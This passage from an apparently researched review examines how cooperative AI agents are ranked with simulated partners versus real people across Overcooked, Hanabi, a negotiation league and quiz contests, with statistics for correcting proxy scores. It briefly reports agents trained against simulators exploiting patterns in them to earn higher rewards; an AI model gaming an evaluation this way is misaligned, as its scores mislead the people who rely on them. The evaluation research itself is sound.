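| ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Cloned proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
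| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.0 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues report a different statistic, Spearman's rank correlation, which also gives ZSC-Eval's partners the highest or joint highest agreement with people.

The plain self-play agent came last in every ranking, so the proxy and human rankings always agree on four of the ten pairs of agents. Without that agent, the proxy's tau falls from 0.8 to 0.67 in Coordination Ring and from 0.4 to zero in Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit, the same three agents ranked highest with the proxy and with people, but in reverse order. A researcher who used the proxy to choose an agent there would have picked MEP, which ranked third of five with people.

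The cloned proxy could therefore identify the weakest agent but ranked the better ones less reliably. This evidence is limited because it covers only five agents and two layouts. Two unrelated rankings of five agents would have a tau of at least 0.4 about 24% of the time, and at least 0.8 about 4% of the time.

### Why proxies and people disagree

Carroll and colleagues' cloned players sometimes got stuck repeating a useless action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in one place. A blocked person might go around or wait for the other player to move, so an agent that resolves these situations well with a clone may not do so with a person.

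In one 2019 test, an agent that planned ahead using the training clone did very badly with H_Proxy. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers made both players always choose their most likely action, and the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

The clones were also much weaker than people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' proxy agreed less well with people in Counter Circuit than in Coordination Ring, though two layouts are too few to be sure.

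Newer studies have not necessarily used better proxies. Kang et al. and Patrick Zhang et al. both built theirs from the 2019 recordings. For CECP, the test clone learned from five games in most layouts and only three in Forced Coordination. These studies recruited new participants but built their proxies from the same small group of earlier players, so their proxy results are not independent.

Another difference is that people learn during a session. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents in the 2019 study always took one route to the serving point, even when someone was in the way. People could learn this and stay clear, but H_Proxy could not. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this learning mostly helped the self-play agents, whose behavior was rigid but predictable, and so narrowed the best response's lead over them.

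If so, the length of a session could change the ranking. People in the 2019 study played with one type of agent across all five layouts, for up to 2,000 steps, while CECP's participants had 200 steps with each agent. Shorter sessions give people less time to learn an agent's habits, so the results should be closer to those with a proxy that cannot learn. None of these studies tested this by varying the session length.

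The order of play matters for the same reason. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 people played three layouts in a row with one agent before moving on to the next agent. The layouts always came in the same order, so people had more practice by the last one. The trial also included teams of two people and one agent, in which the people could adapt to each other as well as to the agent.

People can adapt to a partner without their score changing. In the *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) experiments, pairs of people improved over repeated games as they worked out a shared strategy. When people played with an AI partner, scores stayed about the same, but the people tended to take over delivering the soups instead of filling the pots. A proxy could match people's average score in such a test without dividing the work as they do.

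Some layouts need so little coordination that they barely test it. In Asymmetric Advantages, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 500 points with copies of themselves and 499 with partners from other training runs. Each player can do useful work without the other, so separately trained agents have few habits that clash. When several agents score almost the same, small differences determine their ranking, so a different ranking with human partners may mean nothing.

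Whether a layout reveals differences between agents also depends on the test partners. Wang and colleagues found that Forced Coordination did not reveal them well and that self-play agents did well there. In Kang and colleagues' tests, self-play agents averaged 200 in that layout with copies of themselves but 10 with partners from other runs. Tests with partners that accept items wherever the agent leaves them will miss a problem that shows up with less flexible partners.

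Beiwen Zhang and colleagues attribute their policy trees' uneven results in Forced Coordination to these handover habits. A tree developed with one partner can become tuned to when that partner leaves an onion or a dish on the counter. With a partner that does this at other times, the tree still makes legal moves but scores lower.

Finally, people don't wait for an agent to move, as simulated partners do. The game used to test TALENTS runs at ten steps per second, but people usually make three or four moves per second. Li and colleagues slowed their agents to a human pace for the trial and warn that this may have interfered with long-term planning. An agent whose advantage comes from moving quickly could rank lower with people for this reason alone.

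Other agents are too slow to test with people. Beiwen Zhang and colleagues tested ProAgent, which queries a language model before each action, with artificial partners, and it scored higher than most of the older methods. They left it out of the human trial because of the delay. The policy tree and the coding agents' Hanabi programs don't have this delay.

### Choosing better artificial partners

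Many studies test agents with a held-out population of other trained agents instead of a human proxy. Wang and colleagues criticise this practice because agents trained in similar ways often behave alike, even when researchers try to make them different. The test partners may therefore resemble the training partners more than they resemble people. In their comparison, the self-play partners had the lowest agreement with people in both layouts.

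The results for TALENTS show how much this can matter. Li and colleagues trained the ordinary best response with three different populations, then tested each version with 12 held-out agents that had set preferences, such as favouring certain tasks. These are the scores in their ring-shaped layout:

| Training partners | TALENTS | Ordinary best response | TALENTS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 596 | 289 | 308 |
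| MEP population | 568 | 336 | 233 |
| Agents with set preferences | 648 | 640 | 7 |

When the best response trained with the same kind of agents as those in the test, its score roughly doubled and TALENTS's lead almost disappeared. It had not trained with any of the 12 test agents themselves. Li and colleagues did not test this layout with people, so it is unclear which row is closest to the result a human trial would have given.

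ZSC-Eval's answer is to design test partners with a wide range of preferences and then choose those that require different skills. First, it gives each candidate a reward of its own:

Partner's reward = game reward + sum of (weight × number of times an event occurs)

The events are actions such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot. Partners do positively weighted actions more often and avoid negatively weighted ones. Keeping the game reward discourages partners from sabotaging the team. Each candidate trains alongside a second player that receives only the game reward and becomes an approximate best response to the candidate.

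Two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. A partner that favors fetching dishes and one that avoids handling onions may both do best with a teammate who fills the pots. Testing an agent with many such partners would mostly test that one skill. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the partners' best responses, meaning the teammates that do best with them, instead of the partners. They count how often each best response triggers each game event and calculate how similar these counts are.

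In a simplified case with two partners, if the counts are scaled so that identical best responses have a similarity of 1, the measure is:

Best-response diversity = 1 − similarity²

Two best responses with a similarity of 0.6 have a diversity of 0.64, and identical ones have a diversity of zero. For larger groups, Wang and colleagues use the determinant of the full table of similarities, which is also zero if any two best responses are the same. They search for a group with high diversity, then add less-trained versions of its members to include weaker players.

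They then score agents relative to each partner's best response, as *JaxAHT* does, and average the middle half of the results. On this measure, the agents did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones, a difference that raw scores could have hidden.

ZSC-Eval's ranking of agents in Counter Circuit matched people's ranking perfectly. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the toolkit's developers and covers only five agents. The toolkit may also favour HSP, because HSP trained with partners whose preferences come from a similar kind of reward to those of the toolkit's test partners. Wang and colleagues criticise this kind of overlap between training and test partners elsewhere. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP one place higher than people did, but so did the cloned proxy.

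Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the events by hand and that no list will cover everything real partners do. Writing a reward for a partner who prefers fetching dishes is easy, but writing one for a partner who tries a plan, sees it fail and then starts following the agent's lead is much harder.

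## The Human-Agent Negotiation league and other contests with human participants

Anyone can submit an agent to the Human-Agent Negotiation (HAN) league, whereas the Overcooked studies tested agents that the researchers had built or chosen. The league is part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run every year since 2010. Under the 2026 rules, agents first negotiate with language models that imitate people. Those that do well enough then negotiate with real people, so they should end up with a score from both.

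A negotiating partner is not a teammate, because the two sides' interests partly conflict. Suppose an agent and a person are discussing a purchase. Each of them values every possible deal on a scale from 0 to 1, called its utility, and each has a reserved value of 0.2, which is what they get if the talks fail. The numbers are invented:

| Outcome | Agent | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
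| Deal B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| No deal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both sides prefer either deal to no deal, so they have a reason to cooperate. But the league ranks agents by their own utility, so an agent that persuades people to accept deal A ranks above one that settles for deal B, even though deal B is worth more in total. The league tests how agents negotiate with unfamiliar people, but a high rank does not show that an agent would make a good teammate.

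### Entering the league

The negotiators take turns. On each turn, a negotiator can accept the other side's offer, reject it and make a counteroffer, or end the talks. The agent can send a written message with its offer, for example to explain or argue for it, and the person can reply in free text.

ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes how to enter the league. A team registers on the website, builds an agent and uploads it. The site automatically runs each upload to catch errors, then enters working agents in regular tournaments that update a public leaderboard. Teams can upload new versions until the deadline. To qualify for the finals, they must also submit a short report on how their agent works.

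According to ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation* (2026), a team can write its own negotiating rules, have a language model make the decisions, or combine the two. All agents that use a language model must use the same small one, qwen3:4b-instruct, though teams can change its instructions and settings, such as how much its replies vary. This stops a team from winning just by paying for a stronger model, but also limits how persuasive the agents' messages can be.

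AH2AC2 teams do not see how their agents perform with the proxies until the official run, while HAN league teams get regular feedback and can tune their agents to whatever opponents the online tournaments use. If people respond differently from those opponents, some of that tuning will not carry over to games with people.

### From the 2025 pilot to the 2026 rules

The league ran until 2022 on different software. It returned in August 2025 at a conference in Montreal with a trial of a new interface, described in ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025). The pilot ranked people instead of submitted agents. In three days, 27 participants completed 1,452 negotiations with the organisers' agents for a share of up to $1,000. Each negotiation could last up to five minutes or 100 offers.

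Across the three kinds of scenario, 40% to 49% of negotiations between people and agents ended in a deal, and people's average scores ranged from 30 to 36 out of 100.

The scoring rewarded people for playing a lot. If a person negotiated more than four times in one kind of scenario, only their three best results counted. Someone with a 10% chance of an excellent result in each negotiation has about a 1% chance of getting at least three in five tries, but a 95% chance in 60. The two winners, who scored 95.6 and 95.4, completed 177 and 203 negotiations, or roughly 60 in each kind of scenario. The five highest-ranked people were also the five who negotiated most, accounting for 57% of all negotiations. Practice probably helped them too, but these scores do not distinguish its effect from that of having more tries.

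The pilot also had technical problems. Some negotiations failed suddenly during heavy traffic, and people who had completed more than 100 negotiations sometimes saw the same scenarios again. For a time, the results tab showed the agent's utility as the person's. The organisers said this affected only the display, but it could still have changed how people rated their partners.

ANAC then issued two different calls for the 2026 league. Baarslag circulated one, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (2026), by email on 25 March. The other is undated but probably earlier, because the league's later rules follow the emailed version.

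| | ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), probably earlier | ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), as emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Round with simulated people | Only if there are enough entries | Always |
| Role of real people | Qualifying round and finals | Choose finalists and winners from agents that pass the simulated round |
| Prizes for the best human negotiators | Yes, counting only their best sessions | Not mentioned |
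| Ratings by people | Yes, method not stated | Yes, by questionnaire |
| Public demonstration at the conference | Yes, without affecting scores | Not mentioned |
| Preliminary deadline | Required, 25 May | None |

The most important change is that agents' results with simulated people now determine which agents real people meet. The call describes the simulated people as "personality-adjusted verified LLM negotiators" but does not explain how the organisers verified them. If they differ systematically from real people, this selection could eliminate an agent that real people would have ranked first.

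Dropping the prizes may also matter. The earlier call offered them to encourage people to take the negotiations seriously. Someone paid the same fee whatever the outcome could accept the first tolerable offer to save time, which would favour agents that open with extreme demands.

### What the frozen leaderboard measures

The league's page still shows a frozen leaderboard from ANAC's 2026 season, with an agent called Closerv22 in first place. This leaderboard does not reflect the stage with human participants. ANAC's *Tournament 19180* gives the full results behind the leaderboard and labels them "Online", ANAC's term for tournaments that give teams feedback before the deadline.

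The tournament included hagent, which could not enter the official competition because its team had not submitted a report. NegotiatorX, which finished second, is also missing from the list of 19 official entrants, apparently because its submission broke a naming rule.

ANAC does not name the opponents in this tournament, but they were most likely simulated people like those in the official first stage, rather than other entrants. Each of the 24 agents has results from 24 negotiations, and the total was 576. If the agents had faced one another, each negotiation would have counted for two of them and the total would have been 288.

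Luck had a large effect on the order. Scores run from 0 to 10,000, and most agents had many results at both ends. Closerv22 averaged 5,948 with a standard deviation of 4,172, so the standard error of its average is:

4,172 ÷ √24 ≈ 852

LastOffer, in 14th place, averaged 4,777. The difference of 1,171 is smaller than its standard error of about 1,280. This standard error assumes that the negotiations were independent. If every agent faced the same scenarios and opponents, some of the variation affected them all equally, and the true standard error is smaller.

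Earlier tournaments, listed in ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, give a more direct check. These are the ranks of some agents that entered under the same name and version number each time:

| Agent | Tournament 19155 | Tournament 19176 | Tournament 19180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hagent | 1 | 13 | 19 |
| Gunner_Agent | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| T2Agent | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| NegotiatorX | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| NeoNegotiator | 21 | 2 | 3 |
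| AdaptiveBargainNegotiator | 22 | 23 | 22 |

The 22 agents that appear in the tables for both of the last two tournaments kept their order in 167 of 231 pairs, a Kendall's tau of 0.45. A few teams may have changed their code without changing the version number. LastOffer, for example, took an average of 101 seconds in one tournament and under 7 milliseconds in the next. Even so, if the rankings from two tournaments with the same kind of opponent agree only this well, the ranking from a single tournament can hardly agree much better with a ranking by people.

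The results also raise doubts about how closely these opponents resemble people. For 20 of the 23 agents in the final table, at least a quarter of the negotiations ended with a score of 10,000. If that is the score for the agent's best possible deal, the opponents often gave in completely, when many people would probably have walked away.

The agents' messages seem to have made little difference to their scores. Leaving out ANAC's default agent, 11 agents took less than 50 milliseconds on average, too little time for a language model to write a reply, so they probably used fixed rules and prepared sentences. They averaged 4,914 points, while the other 11, which took more than five seconds, averaged 4,873. This suggests that an agent could do well in these tournaments without holding much of a conversation, though people might mark it down for that in the questionnaire. Persuasion could still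 be useful, because the slower agents may have had better messages but worse bargaining strategies.

### The results with people

ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026, with separate awards for "individual advantage" and "subjective evaluation". The first is based on how far the agent's utility exceeds its reserved value, and the second on people's opinions of the agents. In its announcement, ANAC does not name the winners or say whether the same agent won both awards. It refers readers to an archive of the final standings but does not say whether these include each agent's scores with people. The published tournament tables contain no such scores.

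The figures in ANAC's tables therefore can't be used to compare how agents ranked in the simulated stage with how they ranked with people. If scores for each agent were available from both stages, researchers could calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings, and do the same for utility and questionnaire ratings. An agent that bargains hard might win on utility and do badly on the questionnaire. In Siu and colleagues' study of 241 Hanabi players, scores and ratings were only weakly related, even though Hanabi partners share the same goal.

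The screening limits what such a comparison could show. Suppose six of the 19 official entrants reached the human stage. Nineteen agents make 171 pairs, but people would have met both agents in only 15 of them. The eliminated agents would have no human scores, so there would be no way to tell whether the simulated round had eliminated good agents. Sending a few randomly chosen entrants to the human stage would help.

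The human stage would also need many sessions. If scores with people vary as much as they did online, each agent would need about 155 negotiations for a 1,000-point difference between two agents to equal two standard errors. With 24 negotiations each, the difference would have to be about 2,500 points to reach that threshold.

Under its rules, ANAC publishes all submitted agents and reports after announcing the winners. Other researchers could therefore run this test by having both simulated and real people negotiate with the same agents, including those that ANAC screened out.

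The GLEE (2026) competition, held for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, may produce similar evidence. Agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in live games with other agents and with people. If the organisers report the two kinds of game separately, researchers could compare how the agents rank in each.

### Negotiating on the same side

ANAC (2026) plans a new league called Hybrid Intelligence for August 2027 in Kyoto. An agent and a person will negotiate as a team with a third party and receive a score for their joint result. This is much closer to ad hoc teamwork than the existing league is, provided the two have not worked together before. ANAC has not yet published the detailed rules.

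A person might tell the agent that they care most about price. If the agent then concedes on price to get faster delivery, it could undo the person's work, even if it would bargain well alone. The team's result would depend on how well the two share information and divide the work.

A team's score would depend on how well the person and the agent each bargain, as well as on how well they cooperate. The league will therefore face the same problem as RoboCup's drop-in games, where a skilled robot could raise its side's score while cooperating badly. The league could separate bargaining skill from cooperation by having each person and each agent also negotiate alone with the same third party. If the person averages 0.5 alone, the agent 0.6 alone and the team 0.55, the person would have done better to leave the negotiation to the agent.

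### Dice Adventure

Dice Adventure, a game developed at Carnegie Mellon University, puts people and submitted agents on the same team. Three players control a dwarf, a giant and a human, who move through a maze of monsters, traps and stones and roll dice to overcome them. The characters have different abilities, so they need one another. To finish a level, each character must reach their own goal, and then at least one must reach a shared tower.

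Players cannot talk or type and can communicate only by placing pins on the map. A pin beside a monster could mean "stay away" or "help me here", and strangers have to work out which, as they would with a hint in Hanabi.

CoG 2025's *Dice Adventure Human-AI Teaming Competition* (2025) sets out the rules for the second edition of the contest. In the agent track, entrants wrote an agent in Python that could play any of the three characters, uploaded it as a zip file by 31 May and filled in a form about their approach. In the player track, people signed up to play during online sessions in June. The matchmaking system randomly placed them in one of three kinds of team:

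- one person and two agents
- two people and one agent
- three people

It also assigned the characters at random. People could meet the submitted agents or two agents that the organisers had built, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that followed a hierarchical plan.

Random assignment is a strength of this design because the best players might otherwise avoid teams with agents, which would make the agents look worse than they are. The all-human teams provide a baseline for how well strangers do without an agent.

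The planned scoring suits a contest between teams better than a test of agents. A formula totals each team's score over several levels, and the organisers intended to award prizes to the three highest-scoring teams. A weak agent could finish near the top if it were matched with two excellent people. To rank the agents, the organisers would have to average each agent's results over many random teams, much as Stone and colleagues proposed for ad hoc teamwork in 2010. They would also have to account for practice, because people could play as often as they liked.

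The organisers planned to announce the winners in mid-August 2025, but the contest page lists no results. If the organisers release the game records they planned to collect, researchers could check whether agents that did well in teams with one person also did well in teams with two. Agents that did well only in teams with one person might have relied on the other agent in the team and coordinated poorly with people.

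### QANTA

QANTA is a competition in quiz bowl, an American trivia game with two kinds of question. In a tossup, someone reads out clues that get easier, and the first player to buzz in with the right answer wins the points. A bonus question has several parts, and teammates can discuss it. Entrants register, build agents and submit them through a website.

QANTA (2026) calls its competition "Human-AI Cooperative," but its leaderboard scores do not come from live games between agents and people. For tossups, it compares the agent with records of when people buzzed in. The agent gets 1 point for a correct answer before the person buzzed, loses half a point for a wrong answer before then, and gets nothing if it stays silent. For example, an agent that answers correctly after 45 words gets the point if the person buzzed after 60. Buzzing has a higher expected score than staying silent when the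 agent is more than one-third sure of its answer, though waiting for another clue may be better still.

These records contain real human behaviour, but the people in them were opponents rather than teammates, and they cannot react to the agent. A live player facing an agent that usually buzzes early might start taking more risks.

For bonus questions, QANTA measures how much the agent helps a partner. The partner is gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI language model that stands in for a human player. It receives the agent's answer, confidence and explanation, then decides on a final answer:

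Effect = accuracy of the player with the agent's help − accuracy of the player alone

Five of the agents on the leaderboard show how this works in practice:

| Agent | Parts answered correctly | How often the player adopted its answer | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| test-bonus2 | 88.7% | 32.7% | +17.1 |
| QANTA_bonus_v1 | 89.8% | 34.2% | +15.8 |
| qb-phi35-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
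| qb-hermes3-llama8b | 53.6% | 47.8% | −14.0 |
| qb-smollm2-1_7b | 10.7% | 52.2% | −31.3 |

It is useful to measure how much an agent helps the player separately from how accurate it is. QANTA_bonus_v1 answered slightly more parts correctly than test-bonus2 but helped the player slightly less. qb-phi35-mini got everything wrong but did no harm, because the player never adopted its answers.

But the simulated player was poor at judging whom to trust. It adopted answers from qb-smollm2-1_7b more than half the time, although nearly nine in ten were wrong. It adopted the better agents' answers less often, perhaps partly because it often already had the same answer, but that cannot explain why it accepted so many wrong answers from the weakest agents. A person who heard the correct answer after each question would probably stop listening to such a partner within a few rounds, so the agent would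 do much less damage.

People might also ignore good advice, for example if the explanation is long or the agent has just made an obvious mistake. This could change the agents' ranking, including among the strong ones, which differ by only a point or two. To test this, QANTA could have people answer some bonus questions alone and others with a randomly chosen agent, then calculate the same effect. The leaderboard includes no such test and no explanation of how live teams of people and agents would form.

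## When a score with proxies supports a claim about people

The HAN league lets simulated people decide which agents real people will meet, and AH2AC2 ranks agents by their scores with proxies alone. Whether this is a problem depends on what someone wants to conclude from the scores. A developer might use them to claim that:

- an agent will average about 20 points with people
- it will score higher with people than another agent does
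- it will rarely fail badly with people, for example by losing all its lives in Hanabi

A proxy can be good enough for one of these claims and useless for another.

### What each claim requires

An agent's bias is its average score with proxies minus its average with people. To predict its average with people, a developer needs the bias to be small or known well enough to subtract. The two Hanabi agents in the first human trial by Hu and colleagues had a bias of about six points.

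To claim that agent A beats agent B, the developer only needs to know how much their biases differ:

A's lead with people = A's lead with proxies − (A's bias − B's bias)

Suppose A leads B by 3 points with proxies. If the proxies overstate A's score by 6 points and B's by 5, A leads by 2 points with people. If they overstate A's score by 8 and B's by 4, A trails by 1. Playing more games with the proxies would only measure the 3-point lead more precisely. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a similar rule for simulated participants in experiments. If the estimated bias is as large as the smallest difference that matters, the model cannot reliably detect that difference, however many responses it generates.

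A test with proxies can show that an agent rarely fails badly with people only if the proxies create the situations in which it would fail. A clone of cooperative players would rarely get in an agent's way, but some people did in the Overcooked trial by Carroll and colleagues. A bad failure with a proxy is a good reason to investigate, but finding no failures is reassuring only about partners who behave like the proxy.

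If an agent plays n independent games without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 such games with 100 different people, its failure rate with people could still be as high as 3%. Ten thousand such games with a proxy would lower the limit to 0.03%, but only for games with that proxy.

### Interchangeability and correction

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review the use of language models in place of participants in surveys and experiments. They distinguish two ways of justifying this substitution.

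Some researchers argue that simulated and human behaviour are interchangeable. They check that the two match well where they have data on both, then rely on the simulation elsewhere. Others collect a sample of human data for the question they are studying and use it to measure and correct the error in the simulated results. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. They argue that uncorrected simulations can help researchers explore ideas and choose what to study, but that firm conclusions about people require calibration.

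Even rare errors can distort a comparison. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a language model labelled data with 90% accuracy. An estimate based on its labels was still off by about 30%, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time. A Hanabi proxy could have the same problem. If it predicted most human moves correctly but usually misread the kind of hint one agent gives most often, that agent would rank too low.

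The AH2AC2 organisers had no games between humans and the ranked agents that they could use to correct the proxy scores, so they argue that the proxies are interchangeable with human players.

The HAN league's approach is more cautious because real people decide the final result. But even when simulations are used to choose candidates, Hullman and colleagues warn that the rankings are coarser than they look, and that only comparisons with human data can show how much coarser.

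### How well simulated people reproduce human results

Recent tests give good reasons to doubt that language models are interchangeable with people. Most of the models tested were just told to act as a person, whereas the AH2AC2 proxies learned from records of play, so the results are only indirect evidence about Hanabi.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent serving them all. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. More capable language models were not reliably more realistic customers.

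The choice of simulator affects the score too. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed. If two developers test their agents with different simulators, a gap of several points between their scores may be due entirely to the simulators.

Seshadri and colleagues also tested 18 of the tasks with people. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five times with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Some of the difference between the simulated and human results is probably luck, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to make the comparison. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task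 will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the simulated results were less accurate for the second group. A claim about people therefore needs to specify which groups it covers.

Neither study tested whether simulators rank several agents correctly. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability by running ten language models through 12 classic experiments in psychology and economics and comparing the effect sizes with those found in people. The correlation was never above 0.31, while an ideal repeat of the human experiments would reach about 0.93. The models' results did not reliably show which effects are larger in people, just as scores with a poor proxy would not reliably show which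 agents score higher with people.

Training on human data does not necessarily solve this. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, 2026) trained language models on data from a fifth of the participants in a Swedish vaccination trial, then had the models predict the behaviour of others. The predictions were close to the actual vaccination rate in most groups. But the models predicted that a payment would raise vaccination by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, when it actually raised it by 4.7. Across all five treatments, the models were no more accurate than predicting no effect for any treatment.

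A Hanabi proxy could likewise match people's average score but mispredict how the score changes when the agent changes. Batistoni and colleagues add that the human results were too noisy to separate good forecasts from bad ones, so agreement with one small human trial is weak support for a proxy.

### Correcting a proxy score

The simplest correction combines many cheap proxy games with a few matched games:

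Corrected score = average over many proxy games + average of (human score − proxy score) over the matched games

In a matched game, the agent plays the same shuffle from the same seat once with a person and once with the proxy. Here are four matched games with invented scores:

| Shuffle | With a person | With the proxy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| 2 | 14 | 19 | −5 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 | −1 |
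| 4 | 11 | 17 | −6 |
| **Average** | **16.0** | **19.5** | **−3.5** |

If the agent averages 20.0 over 10,000 proxy games, its corrected score is 20.0 − 3.5 = 16.5. This is half a point above its average with people because the proxy scores suggest that these four shuffles were slightly harder than usual.

The correction removes the proxy's bias on average, as long as the people and shuffles are a random sample of those the claim is about. However, each difference contains the luck of two games instead of one. Suppose human and proxy scores both have a standard deviation of σ, and their correlation over matched games is ρ. With n matched games and unlimited proxy games, the variances are:

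Human games alone: σ² ÷ n

Corrected score: (σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²) ÷ n = 2(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ n

The corrected score is more precise than the average of the human scores only if ρ is greater than 0.5. Below that, the researcher would do better to ignore the proxy and use the average.

A weight, w, avoids this problem by limiting the proxy's influence:

Weighted score = human average + w × (proxy average over many games − proxy average over matched games)

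Setting w to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human average. When the two standard deviations are equal and proxy games are unlimited, the best weight is ρ. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the human games:

| Correlation between human and proxy scores | Matched games needed, w = 1 | Matched games needed, best weight |
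|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

Each row gives the number needed to match the precision of 100 human games without a proxy. In practice the researcher must estimate the weight from the matched games, so the saving may be smaller when there are few of them.

A proxy does not have to be realistic for this to work. If a proxy always scored exactly six points more than people, the correlation would be 1, and a few matched games would be enough to correct for the difference. Realism also doesn't guarantee that a proxy is useful. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that if simulated answers were randomly reassigned among the participants, the averages would stay the same but the answers would no longer help predict what any one person did.

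In Hanabi, the correction would probably reduce the number of human games needed only slightly. The AH2AC2 proxies do not represent particular people, so they can predict score differences that come from the cards and the seat, but not that a novice will score lower than an expert. If the cards and the seat explain 10% of the variation in people's scores with an agent, ρ² cannot exceed 0.10, and the correction reduces the number of human games needed by at most 10%.

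The gains in other fields have been modest too. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human decisions as informative as at most 11,275. Batistoni and colleagues found gains of up to 15%, and a simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did almost as well as the language models. Asking Hanabi players about their experience might similarly be more useful than running proxy games, since experts in the trial by Hu and colleagues scored far higher than beginners when both played with a human partner.

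### Agents trained to do well with the proxy

Measuring the correction on a few existing agents and applying it to every new one saves a lot of work, but it is reasonable only if the new agents' proxy scores have about the same bias. Suppose two existing agents score 15 and 18 with a proxy, and 10 and 13 with people. The correction is −5, so a new agent that scores 22 with the proxy should score 17 with people. But if the new agent earned its extra points by exploiting patterns in the proxy's play, it might score only 12 with people.

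In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an AI assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. When the simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user, training raised the assistant's rewards, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

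A predictable simulator may contribute to this. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents trained with a simulator that gave less varied replies earned higher rewards. *LOGIGEN* interprets this as a sign that the agents were exploiting patterns in the simulator's replies, and recommends more varied simulators.

Wang and colleagues describe a comparable problem, in which a correction from one group of people works for another only if the groups overlap enough and the errors stay stable. For a leaderboard, the riskiest case is an agent trained as a best response to the proxies or to a close copy of them, because a correction measured on self-play agents could be badly wrong for it. A new kind of agent therefore needs its own matched games.

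Testing with a second, different proxy can give early warning that a score may not carry over to people. The assistants that Suh and colleagues trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator based on real users, in line with their weak results with people. In *User Simulation in Practice* (2025), Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, who organised three contests involving simulated users, also recommend repeating evaluations with different simulators. In Hanabi, the AH2AC2 proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot give conflicting results for several agents, so a claim about people would be premature.

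### Several games by one person

Someone who plays ten games brings the same experience and habits to all of them, so the ten scores are more alike than scores from ten different people. If r is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people, and everyone plays m games with the agent, then:

Equivalent number of independent games = total games ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Suppose 40 people play ten games each, and the correlation r between scores from the same person's games is 0.3. The 400 games then give about as much information as 108 independent ones. One person's games can never give more information than about 3.3 independent games (1 ÷ 0.3), however many they play. People also learn an agent's habits as they play, so the average over ten games measures something different from the score at a first meeting.

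A researcher who treats games by the same player as independent will be much too confident in the results. Broska and Howes measured this effect in a different kind of grouped data, television news images in which a computer identified politicians. When they treated related images as independent, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Their method groups related observations, so it could be applied to Hanabi by treating each player's games as one group.

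Repeated play is more useful for comparing agents. If each person plays with both agents, A and B, a strong player raises both scores, so their skill largely cancels out of the difference. The researcher still has to use the number of people, rather than games, as the sample size, because some people may play better with A and others with B.

### A study to validate a proxy leaderboard

The following design is for two-player Hanabi, with zero points for a team that loses all its lives. The numbers are illustrative.

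Twelve agents make 66 pairs, and two unrelated rankings of them would have a Kendall's tau of at least 0.4 only about 3% of the time. Chance agreement is much more likely with five agents, the number in the ZSC-Eval comparison. The agents should come from the whole leaderboard and use different methods. At least three should be best responses to the proxies or to copies of them.

Each of 400 people plays one game with each of six randomly chosen agents, in random order. This makes 2,400 games, somewhat more than the roughly 1,900 in the 2025 trial by Siu and colleagues. Each agent plays 200 games, each with a different person.

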